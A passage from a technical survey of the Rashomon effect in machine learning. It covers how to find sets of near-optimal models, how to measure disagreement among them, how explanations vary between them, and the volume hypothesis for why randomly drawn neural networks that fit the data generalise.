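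Heile and colleagues compared PRAXIS with exact methods and with RESPLIT, an earlier approximation. The trees had a depth of at most 5, a penalty of 0.02 per leaf and a tolerance of 3% of the best score. A dash means the method exceeded the limit of 90 hours or 200 GB of memory.

| Dataset (examples, yes/no features) | PRAXIS | RESPLIT | SORTeD | TreeFARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas (4,966, 44) | 0.09 s, 0.13 GB | 12 s, 0.16 GB | 7 s, 0.16 GB | 65 s, 3.7 GB |
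| Taxi (1,224,158, 27) | 1.2 s, 0.9 GB | 32 s, 2.0 GB | 6 min, 3.3 GB | 13 s, 2.9 GB |
| Churn (5,000, 472) | 35 s, 0.3 GB | 43 min, 2.8 GB | 34 h, 22 GB | – |
| Madeline (3,140, 451) | 50 min, 29 GB | 37 h, 27 GB | – | – |
| Higgs (11,000,000, 84) | 40 min, 22 GB | – | – | – |

The number of features affects SORTeD's running time more than the number of examples does. SORTeD takes six minutes on 1.2 million taxi records with 27 features, and 34 hours on 5,000 customer records with 472 features.

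At this penalty, PRAXIS found all near-optimal trees on 20 of 22 datasets where an exact method finished, and at least 99.4% on average on the other two. With a smaller penalty of 0.005, the lowest average was 98.4%. The recovery rate is unknown on datasets like Higgs, where no exact method finishes. The missing trees are a biased sample, because they have early splits that the heuristic underrates. Raising the limit recovers them. A 10% higher limit is enough to find a tree if the heuristic's score is never more than 10% above the best possible score at any of the tree's splits.

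Even an exact list is complete only for the class and score the analyst chose. These methods first turn numerical inputs into yes/no features, so they leave out trees that split at other cut-off points. The leaf penalty narrows the set further. If the best score is 0.30, a 3% tolerance allows an increase of 0.009. An extra leaf adds 0.02 to the score, so a tree with one more leaf than the best tree qualifies only if its error rate is at least 1.1 percentage points lower. The set therefore excludes many trees with nearly the same error rate as the best one.

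### Several model classes and neural networks

An analyst often does not know in advance whether trees, neural networks or something else will work best. In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) look for near-optimal models across several classes at once. Their candidates are 8,000 random settings for each learning method, or up to 48,000 in total. Their repeated cross-validation takes 100 training runs per candidate, so evaluating all of them would take up to 4.8 million runs.

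The TruVaRImp algorithm measures the risk of a few candidates and fits a statistical model that predicts the risk of the others, each with a margin of uncertainty. It includes a candidate in the set if the whole margin lies below the limit and excludes it if the whole margin lies above. The limit is also uncertain, because it depends on the best candidate, which is still unknown. The algorithm therefore next measures the candidate that most reduces uncertainty about both the minimum risk and the undecided candidates. On nine datasets, with a tolerance of 5% of the best risk, it identified members of the set more accurately on average than random search and the other methods tested. The set included models from every class on data about reoffending, but on two other datasets it included no models from a class of optimised sparse trees, because they were not accurate enough.

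Changing a fitting method's settings can miss near-optimal models that no setting produces. Ewald and colleagues illustrate this with a linear regression on 30 data points. The near-optimal pairs of coefficients fill an ellipse, but changing the settings of a standard fitting method reaches only part of it.

For neural networks, the usual method is to train repeatedly with different random seeds and keep the networks that score well. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) describes 116 graph neural networks, and 32 of them came within 5% of the best on validation data. With the same tolerance, all 100 of its tree-based models qualified, because their scores differed by less than 2%. Retraining finds only the networks that the training procedure tends to reach. Decision trees give some idea of how many good models this can miss. On four large datasets, Heile and colleagues repeatedly trained a fast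 tree algorithm on resampled data for as long as PRAXIS ran, and this retraining found at most a small fraction of the near-optimal trees that PRAXIS found.

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a trained network, takes less compute than retraining. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it to generate many likely members of the set. But these are all variants of one network, so the method can miss good solutions that are quite different, and each variant's loss still needs checking.

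The two derivations also apply to a pool of trained networks, with the pool in place of the class, if the validation examples were not used in training. For 116 networks and 10,000 such examples, Δ for the error rate is at most 0.021 with 95% probability. A tolerance of 0.042 then keeps the pool's best network, but a network outside the pool may be better.

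## How much do equally good hypotheses disagree?

Hypotheses in a near-optimal set have similar average losses but can make different predictions for the same person. Researchers have devised several measures of this disagreement, and these measures can yield very different results for the same set.

### Four measures on ten loans

Suppose a lender tests 60 scoring rules on ten past loans. Rules A, B and C make two errors each, and every other rule makes at least four. With a tolerance of 0.1, the near-optimal set is A, B and C. The table shows each rule's estimated probability that the borrower repays. A rule approves the loan if its estimate is at least 0.5.

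| Loan | Repaid? | A | B | C | Rashomon capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.44 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1.0002 |
| 3 | No | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.05 |
| 4 | No | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.05 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| 6–10 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |

Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one member of the set differs from the baseline, the model that would otherwise go into use. If A is the baseline, B differs from it on loans 2 and 3, and C on loans 1 and 4, so the ambiguity is 40%. Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that would change if one other member replaced the baseline. Replacing A with either B or C changes two answers, so the discrepancy is 20%.

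The choice of baseline affects only the discrepancy. Replacing B with C changes four answers, so the discrepancy is 40% with B as the baseline. The ambiguity stays at 40%, because whenever two members disagree on a case, at least one of them disagrees with the baseline. For a baseline inside the set, ambiguity is the share of cases in the disagreement region.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, by Marx, Calmon and Ustun, introduced both measures. In its example, 100 points lie at the four corners of a square, 25 at each, and diagonally opposite corners have the same label. A straight line can get at most three corners right, and four different classifiers achieve this. Any two of them disagree on half of the points, so the discrepancy is 50%. But for every point, some of the four predict yes and others predict no, so the ambiguity is 100%.

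Both measures ignore how far apart the probabilities are. On loan 2 the rules almost agree, yet the loan counts as a full conflict because 0.49 and 0.51 fall on different sides of the cut-off. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, proposed a measure that uses the probabilities themselves. For one case, let pₘ be the prediction of model m, wₘ a weight on that model, and q a central prediction. The capacity is 2 to the power of

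C = max over w of min over q of Σ wₘ · KL(pₘ ‖ q)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with base-2 logarithms. For loan 1, the maximum puts half of the weight on the estimate of 0.1 and half on 0.9, and the central prediction is 0.5. Each estimate is then 0.53 bits from the centre, and 2 to the power of 0.53 is 1.44. Capacity runs from 1, when all models give the same probabilities, to the number of classes, when every class has a model that is certain of it. Hsu and Calmon proved that a handful of models, no more than the number of classes, determines the capacity of a case. For yes/no predictions, these are the models with the lowest and highest estimates.

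Capacity also detects the spread on loan 5, which all three rules approve. But it does not replace ambiguity, because the capacity for loan 2 is almost 1 even though B approves the loan and A does not.

The Rashomon ratio, which Semenova and colleagues introduced, is the share of the hypothesis class that is near-optimal. For the lender it is 3/60, or 0.05. In an infinite class, the ratio depends on how the analyst weights the hypotheses, as Coupkova and Boutin emphasise. In the ten-patient example with ε = 0.1, half of the thresholds between 0 and 1 are near-optimal. If the class included thresholds from −1 to 2, the ratio would fall to 0.17, although the near-optimal set would be the same.

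### Predictions of reoffending

Marx and colleagues measured ambiguity and discrepancy on eight datasets about reoffending and missed court dates in the United States. For each dataset, they searched for the linear classifier with the fewest training errors and used it as the baseline. For each person, they looked for the most accurate linear classifier that reversed the baseline's prediction for that person. If this classifier's error rate was within the tolerance, the person's prediction depended on the choice of model.

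One dataset covers 5,380 people scored by COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool. The baseline's training error was 32.7%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the discrepancy was 17% and the ambiguity was 44%. Two classifiers can disagree on no more than the sum of their error rates, about 66% here, so the models disagreed much less than this limit allows. Across the eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

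Retraining with different penalties would have missed most of this disagreement. Marx and colleagues also fitted 1,100 logistic regressions this way to the COMPAS data, and found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. Retraining therefore gives only a lower bound on how much good models disagree.

The disagreement varied by group. For violent reoffending, the choice of model could change the prediction for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of Caucasians. Watson-Daniels and colleagues measured changes in estimated risk of rearrest and found a different pattern, with ambiguity of 39% for African-Americans, 49% for Caucasians and 98% for Hispanics. They also found that the dataset with the highest discrepancy was not the one with the highest ambiguity, and that both measures changed considerably when they used a different performance measure to define the near-optimal set.

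### Same test score, different behaviour elsewhere

Early experiments on neural networks compared models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They varied only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer.

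On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested whether the models relied on shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On examples that swapped subject and object like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, while guessing would score 50%.

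The models also disagreed on the standard test, though how much depends on the measure. On average, two models gave different labels to 6.9% of the examples. But all 100 models were right on 66% of the examples and all were wrong on 5%. Some were right and others wrong on the remaining 28%, so the ambiguity was at least 28%. Adding models to a pool can raise its ambiguity but never lower it, while average disagreement between pairs has no such tendency, so ambiguities are comparable only between pools of similar size.

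*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues (2022) that the models that used the shortcut lie in a different basin of the loss from the others. Mixing the weights of two models from the same basin keeps the loss low, but moving from one basin to the other means passing through weights with a higher loss.

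D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same problem in many applications. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that perform similarly on held-out data from the same source as the training data. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times with different random seeds. They also trained 30 versions of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between models in brackets.

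| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (ImageNet) | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

A model's score on the standard images was a poor predictor of its score on the corrupted ones. On ObjectNet, average accuracy varied little between models, but two ResNet-50 models still disagreed on 51% of the images, compared with 25% of standard images from the same classes. For BiT, a larger model, the figures were 25% and 9%.

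The medical results were less dramatic. Ten networks that detected diabetic eye disease differed more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Ten classifiers of skin conditions differed more in accuracy on some skin types than in overall accuracy. For one of these skin types, sampling noise seemed an unlikely explanation (p = 0.03), but D'Amour and colleagues describe this result as exploratory.

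Retraining helps to distinguish underspecification from a misleading pattern in the training data. Some skin-lesion classifiers relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspected cancers. The marks did predict cancer in the training data, so the most accurate model for data from that source had to use them, and retrained models should all share the fault. If retrained models fail in different ways, the training data allowed a better solution, but the training procedure did not favour it.

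### Which kind of randomness matters

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella and colleagues separated three sources of randomness in training a network: the starting weights, the order of the examples, and which parts of the network dropout switches off. For each of five datasets, they trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source in each pool and fixing the others. They then kept the networks within a set tolerance of the best one in the pool, using tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

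On the three datasets without images, varying the starting weights usually gave the smallest near-optimal sets but the highest ambiguity, so the number of good models is a poor guide to how much they disagree. The sets were small because accuracy varied more, which left fewer networks close to the best. For recognising spoken letters, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 1.6 points with different starting weights and about 0.9 with different dropout. Adding networks to a set cannot lower its ambiguity, so the higher ambiguity of these smaller sets must come from larger differences between the networks.

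The kinds of randomness differed less on images, but Apicella and colleagues also used a different type of network for images, so their experiment cannot show whether the data or the network caused this. Ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10 but was typically below 20% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using five seeds for each size. They measured the average KL divergence between the models' probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). Between training steps 256 and 2,000, the predictions moved sharply apart even though all the models were improving. Larger models then slowly became more similar again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. The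 models agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones, and on rare words they finished further apart than they had started.

*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) found less variation on tests of grammar. The best and worst of three seeds differed by a mean of 0.061 and a median of 0.020 on a learning score from 0 to 1, across 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and model configuration. But these are overall scores, so models with equal scores may still have failed on different sentences.

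Seeds can also affect safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports results from fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter Llama model on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. In the most extreme case, the fine-tuned model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. All these models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Fehlauer and colleagues' trend suggests that larger models agree more, but they measured it only up to 410 million parameters.

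### Feature importance as a range

Equally good hypotheses can also give different explanations, even when their predictions match. A common way to measure a feature's importance is to shuffle its values among the cases and see how much the model's error rises. Suppose two yes/no features agree for 90% of applicants, and the outcome equals their shared value in those cases. For the other 10%, each feature matches the outcome half of the time. A rule that uses only the first feature and a rule that uses only the second both have an error rate of 5%, but shuffling the first feature raises the error of only the first rule.

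If each value is equally common, shuffling the first feature raises the first rule's error to 50%, so the feature's importance to that rule is 45 percentage points. Its importance to the second rule is zero, because that rule ignores it. Each figure correctly describes one model, not the data. Across the near-optimal set, the feature's importance spans a range that includes both 0 and 45 points. Because the range includes 0, good predictions do not require this feature. If the lower end were well above zero, every good model in the class would rely on it.

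*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the set of near-optimal hypotheses. It cites Brunet and colleagues (2022), who found that models with nearly identical accuracy had contradictory explanations. For instance, the same feature counted for a prediction in one model and against it in another.

The ranges can be wide. Ewald and colleagues computed feature importance for near-optimal decision trees on the COMPAS data, scaling it so that each model's most important feature scored 1. The importance of two features that record the number of previous offences ranged from 0 to 1, so each was useless to some good trees and the most important feature for others. When the set included other types of model, most models gave one of these features an importance between 0.25 and 0.6. A range from a single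 model class can therefore mislead readers about what good models in general rely on.

Apicella and colleagues compared explanations only for pairs of networks that predicted the same class. On the non-image datasets, networks with different starting weights shared fewer of their most influential inputs than networks that differed in example order or dropout. Widening the tolerance made little difference on images, which suggests that even the best networks there relied on different evidence.

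An importance range is also uncertain because it is estimated from a sample. To account for this, Donnelly and colleagues widen the range by using the enlarged set from their recovery theorem and adding a margin for estimating each model's importance. A third correction covers unrecorded variables, and requires the analyst to set a limit on how badly a rule that is right for one hidden subgroup can predict for everyone. Unlike the two sampling corrections, it does not shrink as data accumulate. In data on loan defaults, the share of accounts with an outstanding balance seemed important when it was the only feature observed, but its range contained zero once the models included other features.

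### What more data would settle

Some disagreement exists only because the sample is too small to rule out the worse model. If two classifiers disagree on a share p of cases, the difference between their error rates on n fresh examples has a standard error of at most √(p/n), since the cases on which they agree cancel out. On the COMPAS test data, the baseline had an error rate of 33.4% and the rival that changed the most predictions had 34.5%. They disagreed on 15.1% of about 1,076 people, which gives a standard error of 1.2 points, so the difference of 1.1 points could easily be chance. If the true difference is that large, it would equal two standard errors in a sample of about 5,000 people.

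Noise from a finite test set can make equally good models look different. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 runs of training BERT to recognise paraphrases. The error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation of the risk itself was only 0.21. For a larger version of BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation in test error came from real differences in risk.

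More data reduces disagreement only if the tolerance ε shrinks too. In the ten-patient problem, thresholds with an excess risk of at most 0.02 lie within 0.025 of the best threshold, 0.4, and disagree on about 5% of patients. If the learner keeps ε at 0.02, they will still disagree on about 5% after a million examples. Reducing ε to 0.002 as the sample grows lowers this to 0.5%.

Other disagreements remain even with unlimited data and a tolerance of zero, because the hypotheses have exactly the same risk. If a quarter of cases come from each corner of Marx and colleagues' square, for example, all four classifiers have a risk of 25%. The remedy here is a class that can combine the two features, because it would contain a perfect rule.

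Hypotheses can also agree on the source and disagree only outside it. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of forecasting an epidemic from its early days. In a standard model, infections at first grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a patient is infectious. The values β = 1.3 and D = 1 give a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so do β = 0.35 and D = 20, so both pairs fit the early case counts equally well. But the first pair implies that 3% of the population is infected at once at the peak, and the second implies 58%.

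More counts from the early phase would only make the estimate of the growth rate more precise, whereas measuring how long patients stay infectious would distinguish between the hypotheses. Similarly, the standard test barely distinguishes the 100 BERT models, but testing them on sentences with swapped subjects and objects does. A narrow spread of scores on held-out data is therefore no evidence that the models will agree on data from a new source.

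### Large sets and simple models

Semenova and colleagues argue that a large near-optimal set also has an advantage, because if many models in a complex class are accurate, one of them is probably simple. The easiest version of the argument treats the simple models as a random sample from the class. If the Rashomon ratio is r, the probability that none of m random models is near-optimal is (1 − r)ᵐ. For a ratio of 0.18, the lowest that Coupkova and Boutin found for straight-line classifiers on two clouds of points, 16 random models are enough to give a 95% probability that at least one is near-optimal. Choosing the best of so few models also carries little risk of overfitting.

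The argument also needs a condition on how simple models are spread through the class, because they are not a random sample of it. Semenova and colleagues take this condition from approximation theory, which studies how well one class of functions can approximate another. For example, if the simple thresholds are the multiples of 0.1, any unbroken range of near-optimal thresholds wider than 0.1 must contain one. But if the near-optimal thresholds form ten separate ranges, each 0.02 wide, all ten can fall between the multiples, so even a high ratio, here 0.2, does not guarantee a simple near-optimal threshold.

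Semenova and colleagues studied classes of decision trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree on 52 datasets. At first, larger classes lowered the training error while the Rashomon ratio stayed about the same or rose. Beyond some point, the error hardly fell and the ratio declined. The class at this turning point was often a good choice for predicting new data. When the ratio was large, different learning methods tended to perform similarly, and accurate simple models existed.

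This suggests running several standard methods and checking whether their scores are close before starting the much slower search for a simple model. Close scores are only indirect evidence of a large near-optimal set, and "large" is relative, since a ratio of 10⁻³⁹ counts as large for decision trees. Apicella and colleagues cite a later result by Semenova and colleagues (2023) that noisier data tend to enlarge the near-optimal set. Where outcomes are hard to predict, a simple rule is therefore more likely to be as accurate as a complex one, but equally good rules can also disagree on more cases because their error rates are higher.

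## What happens if one near-optimal hypothesis is drawn at random?

A large near-optimal set can contain both good and bad hypotheses, so drawing one at random works well if good hypotheses make up nearly all of the set and badly if they are rare. Researchers have studied this mostly for neural networks, because ordinary training finds networks that predict well even though bad ones fit the sample equally well.

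### Networks that can fit anything

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) describes a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, once with the real labels and once with random ones. The network fitted both training sets perfectly. Random labels carry no information about new images, so training on them gave a risk of 0.9, which is chance level for ten equally common classes. Bounds based on VC dimension hold for every source, so they must allow for the same risk with the real labels. Yet networks that fit real labels exactly often predict new images well.

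One explanation is that the training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), may favour unusual solutions that predict well, a tendency known as implicit bias. For example, when a straight line can separate two classes, SGD on a linear classifier converges to the separating line farthest from the nearest training points.

The other explanation is the volume hypothesis, which Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. Under this hypothesis, the weight settings that fit the sample and predict well fill far more space than those that fit it and predict badly, so SGD would find a good network simply because most fitting networks are good. Bad ones do exist, and in a talk on this work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang describes a version of LeNet, a small image classifier with over 10,000 weights, that can fit up to 32 training images and still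 misclassify all 10,000 test images.

An early argument for the hypothesis came from changing the training algorithm. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained the same network with 11 gradient methods and 2 methods that use no gradients, and all 13 trained networks predicted far better than a linear model. But these methods may share a bias, since they all search step by step for a lower loss, so a direct test has to draw at random from the networks that fit the training data.

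### Why volume matters

The simplest way to draw a near-optimal hypothesis at random is guess-and-check. The learner draws a hypothesis at random, checks whether it fits the sample, and repeats until one does. The result is a random member of the version space. With a tolerance above zero, the learner stops at the first hypothesis whose empirical risk is low enough. For the ten patients, a threshold drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has the minimum empirical risk with probability 0.2, so the search takes five draws on average.

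The learner draws hypotheses from a distribution π, called the prior. Let p be the probability that a hypothesis drawn from π fits all n examples. For the zero-one loss, a short derivation relates p to the risk of the hypothesis that guess-and-check returns.

A hypothesis h fits all n examples with probability (1 − R(h))ⁿ, which is at most exp(−nR(h)). If h scores exp(nR(h)) when it fits and zero when it does not, its expected score is at most 1, because the probability of fitting is at most 1/exp(nR(h)). This holds for every h, so it also holds for one drawn from π before anyone sees the sample.

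Guess-and-check keeps only the hypotheses that fit, which are a share p of all draws. The average of p·exp(nR(h)), over samples and accepted hypotheses, is therefore at most 1 as well. A quantity that is never negative and has an average of at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ ( ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ) ) / n

This is the bound for a finite class in the realisable case, ln(N/δ)/n, with the number of hypotheses N replaced by 1/p. Guess-and-check tries about 1/p hypotheses before it stops, so it overfits about as much as a search through a class of that size.

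Suppose p, the fraction of random weight settings that fit 1,000 examples, is one in a million. With δ = 0.05, the bound is (13.8 + 3.0)/1,000, or about 0.017. The number of weights affects the bound only through p. If the labels are random coin tosses instead, p is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ on average, because each hypothesis matches one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings. The bound is then about 0.70, which is too high to be useful, and this is correct because no hypothesis can predict coin tosses. So p distinguishes real labels from random ones, even though the network can fit both.

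Guess-and-check is rarely practical, because the number of draws grows much faster than the bound as p shrinks. With 1,000 examples, a p of e⁻¹⁰⁰ still gives a fairly good bound of 0.10, but guess-and-check would need about 10⁴³ draws.

The result also depends on the prior, which has to be fixed before the sample is seen. In the club example with 1,000 people and an empty club, suppose the prior gives every possible membership list the same probability. After 100 random examples, about 95 different people have the label "none". A randomly drawn list that fits the sample includes each of the remaining 905 people with probability 1/2, so its risk is about 0.45. If the prior instead gives the empty list a probability of 1/2, the version space is the same, but p is at least 1/2, the bound is 0.037, and the draw is almost certain to be right about everybody.

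### PAC-Bayes bounds and Gibbs learners

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this reasoning to hypotheses that do not fit perfectly, and to other ways of drawing them. Let ρ be the distribution from which the learner draws after seeing the sample. In McAllester's 1999 version, which Wang and Yang (2026) give in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, the loss lies between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every ρ satisfies

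average risk ≤ average empirical risk + √( (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + 2.5·ln n + 8) / (2n − 1) )

where both averages are over hypotheses drawn from ρ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ‖π), here with natural logarithms, measures how far the learner has moved away from the prior.

For a draw from the near-optimal set, ρ is the prior restricted to that set. If the set has prior probability p(ε), each member is 1/p(ε) times as likely under ρ as under the prior, so the divergence is exactly ln(1/p(ε)). A larger tolerance ε raises the average empirical risk but lowers the second term, because the set has a higher prior probability.

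Suppose only a share of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of all hypotheses fits 10,000 training examples perfectly, while 10% make 200 errors (2%) and the rest do much worse. With δ = 0.05, the bound on the risk of a randomly drawn perfect fit is 0 + 0.115. For a hypothesis drawn at random from those with 200 errors, the bound is 0.020 + 0.043 = 0.063, a little over half as large.

The near-optimal set has a sharp edge. Hypotheses inside it keep their relative prior weights, and those just outside have no chance at all. A Gibbs learner replaces this edge with a gradual decline. It draws h with a probability proportional to

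π(h) · exp(−β·R̂(h))

With β = 0, a Gibbs learner ignores the data and draws from the prior. As β grows, its draws concentrate on the empirical-risk minimisers. With β = 500, one extra percentage point of training error makes a hypothesis about 150 times less likely. In the example above, a Gibbs learner with β = 5,000 almost always draws a hypothesis with 2% training error, because there are so many such hypotheses. With β = 20,000, it almost always draws a perfect fit. The change happens at about β = 11,400.

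Among all distributions ρ, the Gibbs distribution is the one that minimises

average empirical risk + KL(ρ‖π) / β

so it is a form of regularised ERM that chooses a distribution instead of a single hypothesis. It accepts a higher empirical risk than an exact minimiser in exchange for a smaller limit on the generalisation gap.

Many earlier bounds for Gibbs learners are roughly β/n or its square root, whatever the labels are. They are useless for large networks when β is greater than n, since a network that fits random labels would have the same bound. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, derived one that depends on the data. If a draw has no training errors, its risk is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

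2 · ( A + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

where A is the area under the curve of the Gibbs learner's average training loss as β rises from zero to its chosen value. Real and random labels may both end with a training loss near zero, but with real labels the loss usually falls sooner, so the area is smaller.

Maurer and colleagues tested this with SGLD, a variant of SGD that adds random noise to each step so that the network's weights approximately follow a Gibbs distribution. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 8,000 MNIST images to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. With true labels, the training error fell from 0.5 to 0.17 by β = 500. With random labels, it was still about 0.1 at β = 64,000, and the bound there was above 0.5, as it must be for unpredictable labels.

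On the full ten-digit task, a convolutional network had a training error of 0.3%, a test error of 1.8% and a bound of 20%. The bound is far above the test error, but one that had to allow for random labels would be useless here. The 20% is not a strict guarantee, because SGLD only approximates the Gibbs distribution and the known limits on its error are too loose to use. Maurer and colleagues instead rescaled the area by a factor chosen to make the bound correct for random labels, and assumed that the same factor works for true labels.

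### Random networks against trained ones

Chiang and colleagues tested the volume hypothesis directly by using guess-and-check on LeNet to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images from 2 to 32 training examples. They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, kept the networks that fitted all the examples, and compared them with SGD-trained networks. After rescaling the weights to a common size, they found that networks from the two groups with similar training loss also had similar test accuracy.

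In the talk, Chiang noted that SGD would do "much much better" if the networks weren't matched on loss, because most of the random networks have higher losses. The comparison shows that SGD has little advantage at a given loss, but SGD may find better networks by reaching a lower loss.

Peleg and Hein found a second problem: weights between −1 and 1 produce large outputs, so once SGD classifies every example correctly, the loss is already tiny and training almost stops. They repeated the experiment with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, using each method to produce 2,000 networks that fit them. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With starting weights on a standard scale, SGD averaged 96.3%. Guess-and-check did not improve, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number doesn't change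 this network's classifications.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess-and-check. These networks already fitted every example, but further training improved nearly all of them. This suggests that for such small samples, the best networks fill only a small part of the set that fits every example, yet SGD finds them. Networks drawn at random from this set are still much better than chance, so volume explains some of the success.

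Wider layers improved SGD's results but had little effect on random networks, or on the probability that a random network fits the sample. Extra layers made random networks worse, and either worsened SGD's results or left them unchanged. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, though they do not claim that depth is harmful with more data.

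Theory gives the opposite result for depth. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, in which a network without non-linear steps reconstructs a matrix from a few measurements. They proved that guess-and-check falls to chance level as the network becomes wider and approaches perfect reconstruction as it becomes deeper. This setting is much simpler than image classification, but it shows that the volume hypothesis can be true for one architecture and false for another, even on the same problem.

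With more data, guess-and-check takes too long. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, instead estimated how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. They limited every weight to +1 or −1, which makes the number of networks finite, and used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. The walk always accepts a move to a combination with a lower current estimate, but accepts a move to one with a higher estimate only some of the time. Each visit raises the estimate for the current combination, which makes further visits less likely. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates give the relative number of networks with each combination. Each of the larger runs took at least 11 days.

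Pakman and colleagues studied three convolutional networks, with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, on all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For the smallest of the three, the table compares the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training data with the average test accuracy from gradient descent. The last column gives the random network's error rate divided by the trained network's.

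| Data | Training examples | Random fitting network | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

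For all three networks, and for both gradient descent and SGD, the gap fell from 17 to 30 points with 30 examples to between 5 and 14 points with 600. However, 4 of the 12 gaps grew between 300 and 600 examples. Some of these changes are small compared with the variation between training runs.

The trend also depends on how one measures the advantage. When both methods improve, the largest possible gap in percentage points shrinks. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio of error rates also fell for all three networks under gradient descent. But on MNIST it rose, and random networks with 600 examples made about twice as many errors as trained ones. The data therefore support a shrinking gap in accuracy, but not the claim that random sampling is catching up by every measure.

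Pakman and colleagues use the trend to reconcile Peleg and Hein's result with a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, which used larger samples and often found that the most common fitting networks predicted about as well as carefully trained ones, or better. In one of their examples, this advantage disappeared for very wide networks. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) describes an older experiment with a small network and points on a spiral, in which the most common kind of network with no training errors also had very high test accuracy. These results fit the idea that volume matters more as data accumulate, but the experiments differ in much more than sample size, and networks with weights of ±1 are unlike those in ordinary use.

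Networks that occupy a large volume of the loss landscape do not always predict well. Training on a large dataset produces networks that would also fit a small part of it, but training on the small part alone never finds them. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) suggest in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that this is because these networks occupy less volume in the small dataset's loss landscape than the worse networks that training does find. If so, a random draw from the near-optimal set would usually miss them too.

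### Why good networks might be common

When weights are drawn uniformly at random, simple functions tend to be more likely than complex ones, because more weight settings produce them. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) used this in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* to prove a generalisation guarantee for guess-and-check, which draws weights at random until they fit the training data.

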